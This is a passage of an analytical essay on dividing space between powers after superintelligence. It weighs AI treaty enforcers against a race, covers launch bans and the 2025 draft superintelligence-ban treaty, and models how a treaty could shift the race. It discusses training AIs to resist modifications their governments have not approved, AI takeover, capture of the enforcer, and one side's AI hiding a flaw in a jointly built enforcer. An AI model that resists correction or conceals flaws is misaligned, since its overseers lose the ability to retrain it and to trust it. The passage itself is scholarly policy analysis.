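The balance fails if one power gets too far ahead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses whether this could happen soon. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The United States might use that lead to keep rivals out of space, or to put enough missile interceptors in orbit to undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack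 expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. A treaty that relied on deterrence would have to survive even if the United States did use it.

If defence is easier than attack, deterrence could be needed for less time, because owners could protect the galaxies they had settled. But easier defence also makes it more tempting to seize an empty galaxy first, so the powers would still need a way to ensure that each power's probes reached its own galaxies before anyone else's probes did.

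The two powers could wait until their technology had stopped improving, then launch on the same day, each towards its own half of space. A rival probe sent later could not overtake the first ones. If the powers kept watching each other's launchers for several more decades, each would have that long to build defences in its half before a rival could arrive. They would also have to inspect the first launches closely, because a hidden probe sent into the other half on the same day could arrive at the same time as the owner's.

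This plan works only if defenders have a large advantage, probes have already reached their highest practical speed, and no third country can launch on its own. It would leave no ruler over both powers, but also nobody to prevent cruelty or vacuum decay.

The signatories could instead build the treaty into their own AI systems, which would refuse to design, build or launch a forbidden probe. Neyman considers a more conventional treaty for a world in which AI improves gradually and nobody fully trusts it. Each side would disclose enough about its training methods for the other to check them.

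For a treaty dividing space, those checks would have to cover every AI that could launch a probe. If there were 10,000 such systems, the signatories could be 99% sure that none would break the treaty only if each had less than about a one in a million chance of doing so. The systems would also have to interpret the treaty in the same way, and people would have to be unable to launch probes without their help.

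A government that could retrain its AI could leave the treaty at any time. The signatories might therefore train their AIs to resist any change that the others had not approved, and to stop anyone from building an AI without the same rule. This would make their commitment to the treaty much more credible, but it would also put every government under an authority it could not escape alone. Bostrom's definition allows for a singleton without a central office, and this arrangement could be one, even though each country would still own its machines.

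## Weighing the enforcer against the race

Almost every design that could enforce a division treaty leaves some chance that a person, a government or the AI itself will take control of the enforcer. Whether that chance is worth accepting depends on how bad a race would be.

### A break-even comparison

Suppose a race would waste a fraction w of everything people could otherwise have, and would also carry a probability p of losing it all. An enforcer would prevent both losses, but there is a probability q that someone captures it, and capture destroys a fraction d of the value. On average, the enforcer does better if

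q < [1 − (1 − p)(1 − w)]/d.

The expression in square brackets is the expected loss from the race. If the race wastes 10% of the value and has a 5% chance of losing everything, that loss is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. If capture destroys 90% of the value, the enforcer is better only if its chance of capture is below about 16%. The table keeps the 90% figure and varies the numbers for the race. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

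| What the race would bring | Expected loss | Enforcer is better if its chance of capture is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% waste, 5% chance of total loss | 14.5% | 16% |
| 1% waste, 1% chance of total loss | 2% | 2% |
| 1% waste, 25% chance of total loss | 26% | 29% |
| 1% waste, 1% chance of total loss, 10% chance that the winner becomes a permanent tyrant | 11% | 12% |

The second row suits someone who accepts Sandberg's conclusion that settling space need not waste much of it. A 2% limit is very strict because the signatories would have to be 98% sure that nobody would ever capture a system they could not fully inspect. The third row suits someone who thinks vacuum decay is possible and that an unsupervised colony would eventually cause it.

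In the last row, a tyrant who wins the race does as much damage as one who captures the enforcer. Adding this danger alone to the second row raises the limit from 2% to 12%. So the risk of tyranny counts against the enforcer only by the amount it exceeds the same risk in a race.

The limit also depends on how bad capture would be. If capture destroyed only half the value, the limit in the first row would rise to 29%. If it led to suffering so widespread that an empty universe would be better, d would be greater than 100%. If d were 200%, the limit would fall to about 7%.

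The model assumes that an enforcer nobody captures works perfectly. If it prevented only half of the 14.5% loss, the limit would fall from 16% to about 9%.

Averages also don't show who bears the losses. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman reluctantly accepts that the enforcer's rules might need an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so that China would agree to them. That exception could benefit the world overall but be terrible for people in Taiwan. Neyman takes encouragement from the US Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade because the states wanted a union. But that compromise stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the enslaved people it harmed had no say in it. Someone who believes that nobody may impose such losses without consent could reject an enforcer even if it were better on average.

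### One supreme power or many

Bostrom gives reasons for wanting a singleton and for fearing one. A singleton could prevent arms races and a scramble for space, and it could stop competition from favouring ways of life that nobody would choose. It could also prevent a group with a technological lead from taking everything. Such a group might itself form a singleton, but Bostrom suggests that one created in advance could share the benefits more fairly.

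If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today a badly run country may fall behind its rivals or lose a war, its people may leave, and its neighbours' success may inspire reform. An enforcer that guaranteed every signatory's territory would remove the pressure of rivalry and war, though it could still protect emigration and the exchange of ideas.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. If so, rejecting an enforcer might only lead to a different singleton later, perhaps one that nobody planned.

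*The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), treats world government as a danger in itself. In an extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. A 25% chance of capture would rule out the enforcer in every row of the table except the third. But Caplan was thinking of governments run by people, so his figure may be too high for an AI with a narrow and verified remit, or too low for one that nobody could remove.

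Caplan's reasoning applies here better than his numbers do. In an earlier preview on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian regimes last only if each leader's successor stays loyal to the system. While free countries exist, a regime must learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what its future leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. A division treaty could weaken this check even if it left many independent powers. A dictator whose galaxies the enforcer protected could shut out foreign ideas and fall behind other powers without risking defeat.

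The law professor Ilya Somin adds, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, that people could not escape a bad world government by moving elsewhere. He also expects voters to know even less about a world government than about national ones. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50% even under a world government. But he thinks the outcome would be so catastrophic that even a fairly small risk should make people hesitate.

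Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, replies that anarchy has risks too, and that people who study catastrophes tend to overlook them because many of these people are libertarians. Bostrom, quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, writes that the case for global governance and surveillance is roughly as strong as the probability that some technology would otherwise devastate civilisation. The break-even formula behaves similarly. When little is wasted, the limit on the chance of capture rises almost in proportion to p.

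Some critics would rather keep many powers and improve their defences. One reader of Neyman's essay thinks a global monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and prefers to speed up work on defensive technology. The case for relying on defence is most convincing for distant galaxies, where defenders may have a large advantage. On Earth, an engineered virus might be much easier to release than to stop, and attackers may get a few years' head start even where defence eventually wins. No known defence would work against vacuum decay anywhere.

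Neyman wants an enforcer because he expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous even if developers know how to make it trustworthy. If many people had powerful AI, small groups could commit bioterrorism. If only a few had it, a country falling behind might start a nuclear war to avoid being at its rival's mercy. Forethought argues that its enforcer may lock in little more than is needed to prevent catastrophe. It would still leave most choices to the colonists, unlike a plan to fill space with machinery for producing pleasure. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power.

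Another reader objects that if AI might cause human extinction, people should not give it the power to settle international conflicts, and if it won't, they should ask much more of it than keeping the peace. Neyman has in mind a case in between, in which people can trust the AI but not one another's governments. That situation might not last long, and people would need to be confident in their methods for training AI before any country had used them to get far ahead.

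In January 2026, Simon Lermen doubted that today's property claims would survive superintelligence, arguing that property depends on someone's power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold, and an AI stronger than every government would have even less reason to respect entries in a government database. Lermen added that even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

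A commenter who expects AI to keep following its developers' written rules replies that secretly changing those rules would be hard. A chief executive would have to replace the safety staff with people who were loyal and extremely skilled, and the plot would have to go unreported for months. Another commenter asks whether a whole company could more easily turn its AI against the rest of the world. The same worry applies to a group of signatories, who could all agree to an enforcer that cheated everyone else.

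If Lermen is right about the danger, the choice between an enforcer and a race may matter less than whether people can control AI at all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first superintelligence takes everything, whichever option people choose. This reduces the value of both options equally, so the break-even point stays the same. Replacing the race in the first row with an enforcer that had a 10% chance of capture would save about 4% of the total value, while cutting the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 20% would save almost 9%.

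### A ban on launches

The powers could also ban launches until they know more. Suppose they think the chance of capture is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The average is 21%, which is above the 16% limit in the first row, so if they had to decide now, they would do better to race and lose 14.5%. If they could find out first, they would build the enforcer if the chance was 2%, for an expected loss of 1.8%, and race if it was 40%. Their average loss would fall to about 8%. Since they would lose very little by waiting even a century, a small chance of learning this much would justify the delay.

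*How to make the future better* considers agreements on space resources that would expire after a time or take effect only if certain things happened. *Carving up the future* argues that it is much too early to divide even the solar system, but that people could already agree to rule out a few outcomes. Its examples include immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A launch ban would give people time to turn such a list into rules before any colony was out of reach.

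Getting a ban may be hard. 80,000 Hours warns that long delays can require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want to profit from space and governments fear that their adversaries will dominate it. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) concludes from past experience that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed, and that a global space agency might have little authority over states.

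A ban on launches out of the solar system would be easier to enforce than a division of space. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out where a probe was going, because any such launch would break the rule, and nobody would have to police distant colonies. For now, ordinary inspections and satellites might be enough, since a launcher would be hard to hide.

That would change once industry spread around the Sun. A long ban might then need much the same enforcer as a treaty dividing space. But that enforcer would operate in only one solar system, where the signatories together might still be strong enough to correct or retire it.

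Leaders would also be more tempted to cheat on a treaty dividing space than to break a ban on superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders would sincerely keep a ban on superintelligence if they expected to die when anyone broke it. A leader who secretly launched probes would have no such fear and might gain billions of galaxies.

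The powers might therefore do better to ban the AI that would make a launch possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI, and would monitor training runs that use more than 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

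The draft also restricts research, because better methods could defeat limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a task that needs 16 chips today would need less than one in three years, and inspectors would have to monitor personal computers. To prevent such advances, the coalition would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Monitoring researchers may be manageable, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to develop these methods.

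Member states, not an AI, would enforce this agreement. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a forbidden project by other means. The agreement resembles a coordinating enforcer, since it would work only while its strongest members supported it. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members. Other countries could face penalties under rules they had no vote on, so the halt would create a limited form of rule by two powers, though neither would be supreme.

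Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that racing would carry a much greater risk of authoritarianism, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also want narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if a race would give so few people control, but weaker if several companies and countries would reach superintelligence at about the same time and could restrain one another.

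The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single AI project under global supervision. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a shorter wait. According to Axios, the plan holds that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it.

Either kind of ban could make a later race worse. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement warns that if chip production kept growing during a freeze on AI, progress would be much faster once the freeze ended. Likewise, if industry kept growing during a launch ban, the powers could start a far larger race as soon as the ban collapsed. To avoid this, a launch ban would also have to limit the construction of launchers, and perhaps of the collectors that could power them.

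Scher and colleagues warn that delay could undermine their plan, which focuses on the training of new models. They say that once an AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. Writing code is only part of research, but a halt that began now might need stricter controls than the 2025 draft contains.

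### How a treaty could move the race

A treaty that stopped the race to launch could start an earlier race among the signatories to be the strongest when they divided space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes economic power on Earth as a way to get ahead in the next contest over the solar system, or to keep others out of that contest.

Suppose two powers, A and B, will divide 100 points' worth of galaxies according to their strength when they sign the treaty. If both are careful with AI, each gets 50. Either can cut corners on safety to get ahead, which raises its share to 60 if the other is careful. But each power that cuts corners creates a separate 10% chance of a disaster that destroys everything for both. The table shows the points each can expect on average, with A listed first.

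| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 36, 54 |
| **A cuts corners** | 54, 36 | 40.5, 40.5 |

Each does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both do. They get 40.5 points each, almost the same as the 40 they each got in the earlier example of a race to launch, so the treaty has only changed when they take the risk.

The result depends on how dangerous each power thinks its shortcuts are. If each shortcut carried more than a 20% chance of disaster, both would be careful whatever they expected of each other. If the chance were between about 17% and 20%, each would be careful only if it expected its rival to be careful too. Good evidence about the danger could therefore prevent this race even if neither power became less selfish.

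The powers could also agree on equal shares now, before either knows who will be ahead. Cutting corners would then not increase a power's share, and it would lower each power's expected total from 50 points to 45.

But this works only if the enforcer treats the powers equally. If one power could secretly control it and take all 100 points, that power would gain on average from any gamble with more than a 50% chance of success. Powers could therefore take more reckless risks to control the enforcer than to increase their shares.

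To win that contest, a country would have to avoid war with its rivals, keep control of the AI, and stop a small group of its own citizens from seizing it. If it had an 80% chance of managing each, it would have about a 51% chance of managing all three. It could then expect 51 points on average, barely more than the 50 an honest treaty would give it. A leader who put each chance at 90% would expect 73 points and might well take the gamble. Overconfidence could therefore start the race even if the true odds offered little gain over the treaty.

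The powers would have much less to gain from winning the race if they built the enforcer together. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce the treaty between them. But the side with the more capable AI might hide a flaw in the enforcer that the other side's AI could not find, so both would have a reason to race ahead before the joint work began. To prevent that, the powers would have to limit their AI development before they designed the enforcer, and they would need a way to check those limits without it.
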